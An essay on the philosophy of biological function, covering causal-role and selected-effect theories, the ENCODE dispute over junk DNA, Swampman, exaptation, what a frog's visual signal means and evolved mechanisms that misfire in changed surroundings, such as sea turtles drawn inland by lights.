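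Critics have complained that the account lets in almost anything. According to Amundson and Lauder, Cummins answers that some analyses are worth much more than others. An analysis is valuable when the parts do things that are simpler than what the whole does and different from it, and when a lot depends on how the parts fit together. The less this is true, the less reason there is to talk of functions. Cummins is also content to give up the idea of malfunction. On his view, a heart that can't circulate enough blood because of a hole lacks that function.

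Amundson and Lauder, a philosopher and a biologist, defend Cummins because anatomists already work this way. An anatomist can measure how hard a muscle pulls at various lengths, but they say it is "virtually impossible" to establish what past selection did to a particular structure. If functions were selected effects, anatomists could hardly ever claim to have found one. They also observe that selected-effect function coincides with adaptation in the historical sense, so biologists could use the second term in place of the first.

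Many philosophers now accept both notions, which seems right, because "how does the heart help deliver oxygen?" and "why do animals have hearts?" are both good questions. But the notions don't divide quite so neatly between these questions. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists also rely on an idea of normal function when they explain how bodies operate, and that Cummins's original definition doesn't supply one.

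### Wings that never had rivals

In 2002 Cummins raised a different objection to the selected-effect view, which says that sparrows have wings because selection favoured wings for enabling flight. Selection built wings from small changes to existing limbs, so it only ever favoured one slight variation over another. For it to have favoured wings over no wings, there would have to have been a population of wingless songbirds in which a winged mutant appeared and did better, which nobody believes happened.

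Birch thinks the objection is serious but not decisive. He quotes the philosopher Robert Brandon on what a selected effect requires, using the example of flowers that are red to attract pollinators:

- Flowers in the lineage once varied in colour, and some were red.
- Offspring inherited the difference.
- Pollinators discriminated by colour itself, and not by something that went with it.
- Their choices led to the red flowers of today.

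Flowers can meet these conditions for being red even if plants with flowers never competed against plants without them. Likewise, selection of efficient hearts over inefficient ones can explain why hearts pump well.

Birch also tries to defend the larger claim that birds have wings for flying. He compares evolution to a ball dropped on an uneven surface. If the ball ends up at the bottom of a wide hollow, the shape of the surface explains why, and we don't need to know where it first landed or which way it rolled. Similarly, if flying better was an advantage from a wide range of starting points, cumulative selection would have led to something like wings by many routes. This explanation requires a fitness landscape that is fairly smooth and fairly constant, but selection can change the landscape as it goes, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The assumption is probably fair for wings, since the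 physics of flight doesn't depend on how many other birds fly.

A simpler answer is that selection continues after a trait becomes universal. Mutations keep producing embryos with defective hearts, and most of those embryos die. So every generation still includes some defective hearts, and selection removes them because they don't pump.

### Traits with a new use

The reason selection preserves a trait can differ from the reason the trait first spread. Feathers might have spread because they attracted mates, then helped keep their owners warm, and only later helped them fly. If feathers no longer help some species of bird attract mates, it would be odd to say that its flight feathers are for display.

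Godfrey-Smith proposed a "modern history" theory in 1994 to deal with this. A trait's function is the effect that explains why selection has maintained it recently, even if something else explains its origin. On this theory, flight feathers are for flight. A trait that has recently done nothing for its bearers has no function, even if it was once essential.

The obvious difficulty is deciding what counts as "recently". Paul Griffiths suggested using the last evolutionarily significant period, which is roughly a period long enough for a useless trait to have started to degenerate, given the population's size and mutation rate. Fish that live in dark caves tend to lose their eyes, so a cave fish that still has good eyes after such a period is probably using them. Many critics remain unconvinced, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Griffiths's period has no sharp boundary,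 but some vagueness is to be expected because eyes are lost gradually.

In 2022, Joshua Christie and colleagues raised a harder problem about traits that are helpful when rare and harmful when common. Suppose predators learn to look for whichever colour of prey they meet most often. A new colour spreads because it is rare, and loses its advantage as it spreads. This makes it unclear which effect explains why the colour is there. Samir Okasha replied that the problem may be limited if such populations usually settle at a stable mixture. Selection would then keep restoring the mixture, and biologists could at least say what maintains each colour.

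### The functional share of the human genome

In September 2012 the ENCODE consortium, a large project to catalogue what the DNA in human cells does, announced that it could assign biochemical functions to 80.4% of the human genome. Newspapers reported the end of "junk DNA". The consortium had counted every stretch of DNA that took part in at least one biochemical event on a list, such as being copied into RNA or bound by a protein, in at least one type of cell.

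In 2013 the evolutionary biologist Dan Graur and his colleagues published an angry reply. Because they used the selected-effect definition, they looked for signs of selection. Carriers of a mutation that damages important DNA tend to leave fewer offspring, so that DNA changes more slowly over millions of years than DNA that can mutate harmlessly. Comparisons between species suggested that selection was conserving less than 10% of the human genome. If 80% were functional, as the ENCODE project had claimed, at least 70% of the genome would have a function that no mutation could harm, which they considered ridiculous. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues estimated the share conserved by selection at 8.2%.

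In 2017 Graur used a separate method to calculate that the functional share of the genome can't exceed 25%. Every child carries dozens of new mutations. The larger the functional share, the more of these do harm, and the more children each couple must have to keep the population from shrinking. Benjamin Galeota-Sprung and colleagues disputed in 2020 that this kind of argument sets such a limit, so the estimates from conserved sequences are better evidence.

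The consortium's members replied in 2014 that conservation also misses some functional DNA. DNA that became useful only recently in human evolution would not yet look conserved, and sequences can change while still doing the same job. They proposed combining biochemical, genetic and evolutionary evidence. Their position is reasonable but much weaker than the announcement, and recent functions would have to be extremely common to explain a gap between 8% and 80%.

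ENCODE's critics may have used Millikan's definition of function, but ENCODE's own usage is closer to a third one that Amundson and Lauder describe than to Cummins's. In 1965 the anatomists Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert counted all the physical and chemical properties that arise from a part's form as its functions, whether or not the animal ever uses them. Cummins requires a part to contribute to some capacity that is worth explaining, and a protein that briefly sticks to a piece of DNA may contribute to nothing. The geneticist Sean Eddy suggested putting about a million letters of random DNA into a cell and running ENCODE's tests on it, because he expected plenty of activity even there. Anatomists who read "function" in Bock and von Wahlert's sense know how little it implies, but newspaper readers in 2012 presumably took it to mean that the DNA was there for a reason.

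### An accidental double

The best-known objection to historical definitions uses a thought experiment from 1987. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys him, and by chance rearranges the molecules of a dead tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks home and behaves as Davidson would have. His heart pumps blood, but it wasn't copied from any earlier heart and no selection produced it. So on Millikan's and Neander's definitions, it isn't for pumping.

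Millikan accepts that the heart of such a double has no proper function, and that when the double scratches an itch, the scratching has none either. She compares the double to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. In the real world, anything as complicated and well arranged as a heart has the right history, so the way it works now is an excellent sign of its function. But it is only a sign, just as litmus paper turning red is a sign of acidity and not what makes a liquid acidic.

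This position is consistent, and how serious its drawbacks are depends on what someone uses the word "function" for. History matters for explaining why a heart exists, because Swampman's heart, unlike other people's, exists by luck. It is irrelevant to predicting what will happen when his heart stops, since he will die like anyone else. His lack of history also doesn't affect what he pursues. He would walk round a fallen tree to get home, so by the test of changed behaviour he is an optimiser from his first minute.

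Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, think the problem extends beyond one strange example. If two causally identical systems can differ in whether they have functions, then having a function makes no difference to anything that happens. Neander concedes in her 2017 article that functions defined by history have no causal power of their own, but argues that they can still help physiologists explain complex systems. Similarly, the fact that a painting is a copy of a famous one doesn't affect how the canvas reflects light, but it explains much of why the paint is where it is.

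Christensen and Bickhard also argue that the historical view is inconsistent. They say that selection can favour a mutation only if it is already useful to the organism, and that calling it useful already judges what is good for the organism, so the view assumes what it claims to explain. A defender can reply that selection needs only a difference in how many offspring survive. The first animal with a fast liver had more surviving offspring, though fast clearing was not yet its liver's function. Fast clearing became the function of its descendants' livers because of that advantage.

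### Functions without ancestors

Christensen and Bickhard are among the writers who ground function in how an organism keeps itself going. On these *organisational* accounts, a part has a function when what it does helps to maintain the organisation of the whole, which in turn keeps the part in existence. The heart moves oxygen and nutrients around the body, including to its own muscle, which needs both. The noise it makes does not help to maintain the body. Organisational accounts therefore agree with Millikan's that the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make noise, but unlike hers, they also give Swampman's heart a function.

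These accounts also provide a way to judge how serious a failure is. Christensen and Bickhard compare heart failure with mild short sight in a monkey. The historical definition treats the two alike because both depart from what selection favoured. But heart failure is lethal, while a short-sighted monkey may manage by listening harder and staying close to its companions. Defenders of the historical view can leave such comparisons to physiology, but the organisational view includes them.

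Reproduction is a harder case for the organisational account. A sperm cell does nothing to maintain the man who produced it, yet everyone agrees that it has a function. Defenders can widen the organisation to include parents and offspring. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that the account then has the same structure as Wright's, since a part is there because of what such parts did in earlier generations.

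Filan's example of his liver and bank balance is another problem for defining a trait's function by how it helps maintain the system that maintains it. His liver keeps him fit to work, his wages buy food, and the food keeps his liver alive. On a loose reading of the definition, the liver therefore has the function of making money. It is hard to exclude wages for lying outside the body's organisation, since food comes from outside it too. The historical definition avoids this problem because livers are older than wages.

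*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) presents a recent version of the organisational view. It defines a component's purpose as its contribution to "the continued existence of the organization that makes it possible". On this view, an organism's purposes come from within, whereas a hammer's purpose comes from its user. Persistence alone does not give a system purposes of this kind, because flames and hurricanes persist too. An organism also rebuilds the structures that channel its processes, such as enzymes and membranes, as they wear out.

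The parts of a body wear out and are rebuilt over time, at different rates. It seems to follow that Swampman would have no functions at the instant he appears, and would gain them only once his body had started to renew itself. His functions would then still depend on some history, but it would be his own rather than his ancestors'.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also distinguish goal-directedness, by which they mean a bias towards staying viable, from agency. An agent adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. A heart can therefore have a purpose in their sense without being an agent. They offer provisional signs by which experimenters might recognise agency in cells and artificial systems, and describe the framework as a research programme. Until somebody applies the signs to difficult cases, it is hard to know how well they distinguish agents from other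 systems.

### Populations and individuals

All the selected-effect definitions assume that selection explains why a trait is there. Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* that selection explains the makeup of a population but not why any individual has the trait. He imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission test explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can, because each child learned at home or at some other school. Similarly, selection explains why a population consists of animals with fast livers. A particular animal has one because it inherited the genes from its parents, and it would have inherited them even if all the animals with slow livers had survived.

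Neander replied that this leaves out cumulative selection. A classroom test admits or rejects children who can already read, but selection also affects which variants appear later. Suppose that a second mutation occurs once in 100,000 births and makes livers faster still, but only in animals that already have fast ones. If 10,000 animals are born in each generation and 100 of them have fast livers, the improvement will take about 1,000 generations to appear on average. If selection has already spread fast livers to all 10,000, it will take about 10, so selection has helped to create the better liver as well as to spread it.

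The arithmetic is hard to dispute, and a defender of Sober can accept it. It shows that selection helps explain why there are any very fast livers at all, which a filter could not do. Whether selection also explains why *this* animal has one depends on what would have happened otherwise. If selection had gone differently, the animal's ancestors would have had different mates and young, and the animal would probably never have been born. Someone who thinks that an animal could not have had different parents will say there is no possible history in which selection fails and this same animal has a slow liver. That disagreement is about what makes an individual the one it is, so evidence about livers cannot resolve it.

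The selected-effect definitions can hold whether or not selection explains why a particular individual has a trait. Neander's own definition refers only to what earlier parts did and how this caused selection to favour the genes for them. If Sober is right, the function of hearts explains why hearts are common, and inheritance and embryology explain why a particular person has one.

Denis Walsh went further than Sober in *Chasing Shadows* (2000), arguing that selection doesn't cause adaptation at all. One animal eats a poisonous berry and dies, while another's liver clears the poison and the animal survives to breed. Each event has its own causes, and on Walsh's view there are no others. He treats selection as the sum of such events across the population, which no more makes livers efficient than a falling class average makes pupils get worse marks.

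Kenneth Reisman and Patrick Forber objected in 2005 that biologists can change how populations evolve by manipulating selection in experiments. If an experimenter removed the poisonous berries from half of a set of populations, livers in those populations would stop getting faster, which is ordinary evidence that one thing causes another. Walsh's supporters can correctly reply that the experimenter changed what happened to each animal. But someone who turns up the heat under a pan also changes what happens to each molecule, and people still say that the higher temperature made the water boil.

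## Which link in the chain was selected

A liver has many effects, and some of them cause others. Filan's liver affects his money through a chain like this:

liver works → toxins leave the blood → he stays healthy → he goes to work → he gets paid → his balance rises

The livers of his distant ancestors started a chain that began the same way and ended differently:

liver works → toxins leave the blood → the animal stays healthy → it finds food and a mate → it has young with similar livers

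Only the second chain helps explain why there are livers, so clearing toxins and keeping the animal healthy are selected effects. The chains separate after "healthy". Work, pay and the bank balance are further effects of good health in a society that has jobs and banks.

### The liver's effect on the balance in numbers

Some invented numbers show how much of the effect on the balance is due to the liver. Suppose that someone with a working liver has a 98% chance of being fit to work, and someone whose liver has failed has a 2% chance. The balance at the end of the year is 20,000 for a person who is fit and 1,000 for a person who isn't. The expected balances are:

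- Working liver: 0.98 × 20,000 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 19,620
- Failed liver: 0.02 × 20,000 + 0.98 × 1,000 = 1,380

A working liver is therefore worth 18,240, and on the definition that Filan criticised it is a strong optimiser of the balance. But suppose we compare only people who are fit. Those with working livers have 20,000, and so do the lucky few whose livers have failed. Everyone who is unfit has 1,000, whatever their liver is like. With health held fixed, the liver makes no difference, because in this example it affects the balance only through fitness to work. (A real patient might also have medical bills, which would be a second route.)

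The 18,240 is the product of two differences:

(0.98 − 0.02) × (20,000 − 1,000) = 0.96 × 19,000 = 18,240

The liver is responsible for the 0.96, but the 19,000 depends on employers and the welfare system, so it can change even if every liver in the country stays the same.

Suppose a generous sickness benefit now raises the balance of an unfit person to 30,000:

- Working liver: 0.98 × 20,000 + 0.02 × 30,000 = 20,200
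- Failed liver: 0.02 × 20,000 + 0.98 × 30,000 = 29,800

The working liver now lowers the expected balance by 9,600, so by the same definition it has become an optimiser of having less money. It still clears toxins, and the 0.96 hasn't changed. Its selected effect hasn't changed either, because a new benefit can't alter what livers did for our ancestors.

Comparing a working liver with a missing or failed one can mislead in another way. Lewens (2008), in *Adaptation*, considers the question "What would we be like without eyes?" One possible answer is that we would die because our empty eye sockets would become infected, which makes eyes seem to be adaptations for keeping infection out. Similarly, a printer with no ink cartridge won't feed paper, but the cartridge isn't for feeding paper. Lewens recommends asking what would happen if a particular feature of the part were different, such as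 the density of the ink. For the liver, we could ask what would happen if it cleared toxins a little more slowly. A change like that is also closer to the small differences that selection acted on.

### "Downstream from an optimiser"

A commenter on Filan's post wanted to keep the comparison of outcomes but draw a weaker conclusion from it. Bottle caps and livers both come from powerful optimising processes. So if an objective scores much higher with a system present, perhaps the system is "downstream from an optimizer" of that objective rather than an optimiser of it. This works well for the cap, which keeps water in because its designer wanted it to.

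Filan agreed that this was important but replied that the new definition would count the Earth's crust as downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns. There would be far fewer Holiday Inns without ground to build them on, but nobody made the ground for that purpose. The definition would also count his liver as downstream from an optimiser of his income, which he thought was equally wrong.

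The follow-up suggestion was that the system must also be *causally* downstream from the optimiser. This handles the hotel example, since the crust formed long before anyone wanted to build one. But the condition is too weak in general. Suppose Filan gives up drinking because he wants to keep his job. His liver is then healthier because he was pursuing an income, so it is causally downstream from an optimiser of his income. That pursuit explains why his liver is in good condition this year, but not why livers break down toxins at all. The optimiser's objective must also explain the particular feature we are asking about.

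Filan suggested that a better definition might use "natural subgoals". He found this promising because a subgoal is a computational notion. A person who plans to get rich may well have the subgoal of staying healthy. It is harder to see how the idea applies to natural selection, which made the liver without planning any steps.

Another commenter proposed using *mediation*. The liver affects the bank balance through health, so it is better to think of it as a health optimiser. The numerical example supports this, because the liver has no effect on money when we hold health fixed. But by the same reasoning, the liver has no effect on health when we hold fixed the amount of toxin in the blood and the liver's other products. If we keep repeating this step, we end up with a complete list of the liver's physical effects, and we can only call the liver a maximiser of exactly those effects.

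To offset this problem, the commenter suggested a *complexity penalty*, so that a simple description could beat a more exact one. The commenter also thought the penalty might depend on what the person giving the description already knows. For most people, "keeps him healthy" is the best short account of a liver. A medical scientist already knows the technical terms, so for them "detoxifies metabolites and synthesises proteins" is almost as simple and much more accurate.

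Mediation and the penalty together are a sensible way to choose a summary, but they don't identify what selection favoured. The liver's function doesn't change when its owner goes to medical school. The thump of the heart is an immediate effect and very easy to describe, so neither proposal excludes it, and only the history of selection rules it out as the heart's function.

### The flying fish and the fox

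An effect can be essential to an animal without being what any of its parts are for. The best-known examples come from George C. Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), which made biologists much more careful about claims of purpose. Williams considers a flying fish that has just left the water. It can't live long in air, so it must return soon, and it normally does. Gravity is enough to bring it back, so there is no reason to look for a mechanism that does this. Natural selection, which favoured efficient gliding, is needed to explain why the fish takes so long to come down.

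Returning to the water is as important to the fish as anything its organs do, so importance can't be the test of whether an effect was selected. One reason this effect wasn't selected is that every fish that jumps comes down again, so there were never any fish that stayed up for selection to remove.

Williams's other example is a fox that visits a hen house after heavy snow. The first trip is hard work, but it leaves a furrow that makes later trips easier, and the energy saved might keep the fox alive. But he says the fox's paws aren't a mechanism for making paths through snow. Any feature that would suit them to this job is explained at least as well by their use in walking and running. The fox's tendency to look for the easiest route is clearly an adaptation, and it makes use of the path that the paws happened to leave.

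Williams therefore reserves "function", "goal" and "purpose" for effects that selection shaped the machinery to produce, and calls everything else simply an effect. The function of an apple is to reproduce and disperse the tree, while its contribution to the economy of Kalamazoo County is an effect. By the same test, Filan's bank balance is also an effect.

In the closing chapter, *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, Williams adds that biologists should assume an effect is due to chance or physics unless they have clear evidence of machinery designed to produce it. By this rule, they can say that egg-laying is the purpose of a turtle's trip up the beach, but not that lemmings go into the water in order to drown. He admits that biologists had no agreed procedure for judging such evidence, and he relies on informal arguments about how precisely and economically a part does its job. These arguments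 work well for eyes but are less decisive for the human mind. Williams himself doubted that selection ever directly favoured advanced mental abilities, a view that was controversial at the time.

### Feathers that came before flight

Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, complained that biologists used "adaptation" both for features that selection built for their present role and for any feature that is useful now. They kept the word for the first kind and coined *exaptation* for a useful feature that evolved for another role, or for none, and was later co-opted for its present one.

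They take one example from Darwin. A young mammal's skull bones have not yet fused, which helps it through the birth canal. But the skulls of young birds and reptiles have the same unfused joints, or sutures, and these animals only have to get out of a broken egg. Darwin inferred that the sutures didn't arise to make birth easier, although mammals may now depend on them for it.

Gould and Vrba's main example is another possible history of feathers:

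- Feathers first spread because they kept animals warm.
- Larger feathers on the arms then spread because they helped running animals catch insects.
- The feathered arms made simple flight possible, and selection went on to change the skeleton, feathers and nervous system for flying.
- The black heron of Africa now also spreads its wings over shallow water like an umbrella, and their shade helps it see fish.

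At each stage a feature that evolved for one use became available for another, and selection then modified the animal for the new use. The heron's wings look the same as those of related species that don't fish this way. So its wings are exaptations for giving shade, while the inherited habit of spreading them is an adaptation for fishing.

Gould and Vrba did not claim that this history was correct. They said that a fossil of a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds would settle part of it. Live Science's *Exaptation* reports that the earliest feathers belonged to dinosaurs that couldn't fly. This is good evidence that feathers didn't originate for flight, but it leaves open whether they originated for warmth.

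Sterelny and Griffiths see little use for the term "exaptation". They ask why the first of many selection pressures should have a special status. An explanation of why there are so many feathers in the world has to include flight as well as warmth. They therefore call a trait an adaptation for every past use that helps explain why it still exists. Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* raises a related objection, using penguins as an example. Selection has modified their wings for swimming, so the wings are adaptations in the ordinary sense, and a change of use doesn't require a new word.

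Lewens defends the distinction by separating *selected for* a task from *shaped for* it. He imagines a fox born, by a freak accident, with a complete pair of working wings. It catches more chickens than other foxes, its cubs inherit the wings, and soon most foxes have them. There has been selection for flying, but selection did nothing to build the wings. Gould and Vrba call a feature an "adaptation" only if selection shaped it for its task, and selection can favour an old feature for a new use long before it has altered the feature much.

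This seems right, but for explaining why a trait is still around, Sterelny and Griffiths's broader notion is the one that matters. Warmth and flight can both be selected effects of feathers. (Gould and Vrba call the operation of an exaptation an "effect", but this isn't the same as a further effect, because it may have helped keep the trait.)

Earning money could in principle become a selected effect of livers in the same way. Over many generations, people with better livers would have to earn more and leave more descendants because of the extra money. For now, earning money is more like reading, which Sterelny and Griffiths think is probably a side effect of older mental abilities. Those abilities haven't changed in the few thousand years since literacy began to spread.

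### Several selected effects in a row

Setting the money aside still leaves several links in the liver's chain. Livers cleared toxins, which kept animals healthy, which let them have young, and all of this contributed to the spread of livers. Neander made the difficulty vivid in 1995 with a population of antelopes in which a new form of haemoglobin spreads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets out the steps:

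1. The haemoglobin takes up more oxygen.
2. The antelopes can therefore move to higher ground.
3. There they find richer summer pasture.
4. They become better fed, healthier, more vigorous and more attractive to mates.
5. They survive and reproduce more.

If the function of the haemoglobin is whatever it did that caused selection to favour it, then all five steps qualify.

The philosopher David Papineau proposed a way to choose, as part of a theory of what desires are about. He starts with what the whole animal does and divides this into the contributions of its parts, stopping when the part in question appears as a single unit. The part's "specific function" is its immediate effect in that analysis. For haemoglobin this would be taking up oxygen, and for the liver it would include clearing toxins. Reaching high pasture also takes legs and eyes, and staying healthy takes most of the body,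 so neither is the specific function of haemoglobin or the liver. Critics dispute whether the rule always gives a single answer, but it handles these cases well.

For livers, it matters little which link we choose, because we can list them all in order and leave out nothing important. Livers clear toxins, which keeps animals alive, which helps them reproduce. Williams thought that biologists needed a way to specify how one function is subordinate to another, and for livers this is easy.

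### What the frog's eye detects

The choice matters more when it determines whether an animal has made a mistake. A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In its natural surroundings these are usually flies, so the frog gets fed. It will also snap at a small pellet that somebody rolls past, because the pellet sets off the same signal in its visual system. If that signal means "food", it is false and the frog has made a mistake, but if it means "something small, dark and moving", it is true and the frog was just unlucky.

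Many philosophers want to explain what such signals mean by what selection favoured them for, an approach known as *teleosemantics*. In 1990 Jerry Fodor argued that selection history can't settle what a signal means. Suppose, unrealistically, that all flies, and only flies, are small, dark, moving things in the frog's environment. Then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things are equally good for the frog. We can describe its detector as selected for either one, and the record of successes fits both descriptions equally well.

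The greenish livers posed a similar problem because their colour and speed always occurred together, and we solved it by looking at how livers work. The same method helps with the frog. An insect's size, darkness and movement set off the frog's snap, and its nutrients fed the frog. Being a fly made no difference at either step, since any other nourishing insect that looked and moved the same way would have worked as well. But this leaves two candidates, the look of the prey and its food value, and each was essential at a different link. This problem remains even if we drop Fodor's assumption that the two always go together.

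Neander's answer starts from what the frog's visual system responds to, which is anything small, dark and moving. Ancestral frogs whose visual systems responded to such things caught more food. The system can't detect nutrients, so selection can't have favoured it for detecting them. According to Neander, the signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there, and it is correct even when the thing is a pellet.

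Neander argues that this reasoning does not extend further back, to the pattern of light on the frog's retina. Selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

Millikan starts from the part of the frog that uses the signal, which she calls the *consumer*. Here the consumer is the machinery that aims and fires the tongue, and its function is to supply the frog with food. She asks what had to be true when ancestral frogs fed successfully by acting on the signal. They succeeded because food was there, so the signal means "frog food here now", and it is false when the pellet triggers it.

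Critics object that success required much more than food. An infected fly might have killed the frog, and so might a crow standing nearby. Neander argued that on Millikan's theory the signal would have to mean something like "uninfected food, with no crow around". Millikan replies that the signal could mean this only if the visual system had the function of producing signals that match that condition. The system would then have to be sensitive to something that carries information about infections and crows, and nothing reaching the frog's eye does. This reply seems vulnerable because, if most flies are healthy, a moving speck is nearly as good a sign of healthy food as of food.

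Neander's theory faces the opposite worry, that it leaves hardly any room for mistakes, but it does leave some. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a brain region, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. These are not small, dark, moving specks, so the signal is false. Neander also argues that her answer fits the science of vision better, because mainstream theories hold that the brain represents an object's visible surface before it represents anything deeper.

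Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu, separate the two answers more clearly. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy being in this state, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are no snorf here. Pietroski finds this unbelievable, since a modern kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. On Neander's theory, the state means "red". Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red.

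Avoiding snorf is a better reason, as Price rightly says, but it isn't the kimu's reason. They change course to follow the flag when it moves, but not when the snorf move. In the terms used here, the kimu pursue red, and escaping the snorf is a selected effect of the mutation. Millikan's theory identifies the benefit that explains why the mechanism spread, while Neander's identifies what the mechanism responds to.

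The same division removes much of the difficulty about the frog's functions. Selection favoured the visual system for signalling when something small, dark and moving appeared, and it favoured the tongue machinery for getting food. These claims are about different parts, so both can be true. Both also predict the same response to a pellet, so we can't decide between them by rolling more pellets past the frog.

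Philosophers still dispute what the frog's signal means. Nicholas Agar combines the two answers into "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez prefers something close to "fly", because being a fly explains why the look and the nourishment so often go together. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists attempts by more than a dozen philosophers to solve the problem, and notes that the problem has done much to make the whole approach seem doomed. Others think no solution is necessary. Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that the frog's signal is somewhat indeterminate, in the harmless way that vague words are, and that human beliefs needn't be. This would also explain why philosophers have been unable to agree on what the signal means.

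## What evolved mechanisms do when circumstances change

Frogs got food by snapping at small, dark, moving things long before anyone rolled pellets past them. A frog that snaps at a rolling pellet is doing the same thing, but it gets no food because someone has substituted a pellet for prey.

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides call individual organisms "adaptation-executers rather than … fitness-maximizers", in a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*. An adaptation-executer runs the mechanisms that selection left it with, whether or not they now raise its fitness. They reason that selection can't adjust one animal's behaviour to suit a particular situation. It can only change which mechanisms are common, and that takes generations.

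Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue this more fully in *The Past Explains the Present*. An animal gets its genes at conception, before the conditions it will live in exist. If its behaviour nevertheless suits those conditions, either this is luck or the animal has a mechanism that produces the behaviour. Apart from intelligent manufacture, only selection builds such complicated mechanisms, and it built this one under past conditions. So the behaviour suits the present only as far as the present resembles the past in the respects that matter to the mechanism. Present selection can't explain how today's animals are built, because it shapes only future animals.

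Evolved mechanisms respond to cues that were useful because they went with some result. If the result changes but the cue stays the same, we would expect the animal to keep following the cue.

Tooby and Cosmides accept that animals have goals, and that some psychological mechanisms use feedback to change behaviour until the world matches a state that the brain represents. They object to people speaking of evolution's "goal" and then attributing that goal to the animal. An adaptation-executer can therefore also be an optimiser, if one of its adaptations is an ability to pursue things such as water or a mate.

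### Geese, beetles and turtles

In 1938 Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of her nest. She stretches her neck over the egg, hooks her bill behind it and draws it back towards her, with small sideways movements that keep it from slipping away. If someone removes the egg after she starts pulling, she usually completes the pull, but the sideways movements stop. So the goose corrects for a wobbling egg but not for a missing one, presumably because eggs often wobbled in the past and hardly ever vanished.

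The entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported a more harmful case from Western Australia in 1983. Male jewel beetles were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown and shiny like the females and had small bumps that reflected light in a similar way. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. They saw six males mount bottles in all, and none left until somebody pulled him off. Six beetles are too few to show how common the mistake was.

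Newly hatched sea turtles dig themselves out of the sand at night and crawl towards the brighter horizon. On a dark beach this is normally the sea, because water reflects the sky and dunes don't. Lights behind the beach can draw the hatchlings inland, where many die.

Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of hatchlings crawl towards the brighter side. If the sea is brighter than the land, 95% head for the water. After a hotel opens behind the dunes and makes the land side brighter, 95% still crawl towards the brighter side, but only 5% head for the water. An observer who recorded only how many reached the sea would think the hatchlings' behaviour had broken down.

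In these situations, which biologists call *evolutionary traps*, a cue that once led animals to a good choice now leads them to a bad one. A trap needn't be permanent. If some hatchlings rely less on brightness and the tendency is heritable, selection will favour them, provided enough turtles survive for long enough.

### The wasp and the cricket

For decades the standard illustration of mindless behaviour was the digger wasp *Sphex*. In the usual version, a female paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it on the threshold, goes inside as if to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls it in. While she is inside, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away. She drags it back to the threshold and goes inside again. The experimenter repeats this forty times, and she never pulls the cricket straight in.

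In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced how this account became famous. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, told it in a 1963 book about the brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett referred to it over some thirty years, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Many others repeated it as a fact about all *Sphex* wasps.

Wooldridge's probable source was a popular 1931 textbook by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. Wooldridge left out a result reported in the same paragraph. Two other naturalists, the Peckhams, tried the experiment on an American *Sphex*, and after they had moved her prey several times, she dragged it straight into the burrow.

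The original experimenter, the French naturalist Henri Fabre, had mixed results too. In 1879 he described the wasp that outlasted him through forty trials, and said that others in her colony were equally stubborn. In a second colony some distance away, a wasp dragged the cricket in by its antennae at once after two or three trials, and her neighbours eventually did the same. The next day, in a third place, the wasp he tested was fooled every time.

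Later researchers repeated the test on several kinds of digger wasp, and Keijzer found no such study after 1985. He concludes that endless repetition isn't the standard result and that many wasps skip the inspection after a few trials. In some cases there are also practical reasons to inspect again.

The story is therefore poor evidence that insects are rigid. The corrected version may not count against Tooby and Cosmides, since their thesis doesn't require rigidity. A wasp that drops the inspection after three failures is still running a mechanism produced by selection, one that lets her abandon the routine. But the wasps do show that nobody can predict from the thesis alone how much disturbance a mechanism can handle. Fabre's two colonies belonged to the same species, and he discovered only by experiment that they differed.

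### Sugar, fat and tobacco

Humans have greatly changed their own surroundings, including their food. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay on the Read the Sequences website, Yudkowsky applies the thesis to taste. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and valuable, and people who liked them left more descendants. A scoop of ice cream now contains more sugar, fat and salt than any food available then. He says that someone who deliberately aimed to spread their genes would refuse a biscuit unless they were starving, but most people eat biscuits even when they aren't.

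According to the wiki article, if taste buds worked towards fitness, people on a diet with too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. Appetite does fall after a large meal, but this feedback works over hours, and years of plentiful food don't reverse anybody's preference for cheeseburgers.

Yudkowsky also says that eating too much chocolate leads to fewer dates and so to fewer children, but he gives no figures. The argument doesn't need this claim, because, as the anthropologist Symons points out in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), the taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone now. Symons even thinks that fast food may reveal more about human appetite than hunter-gatherer diets do, because it shows what people choose when hardly anything limits their choice.

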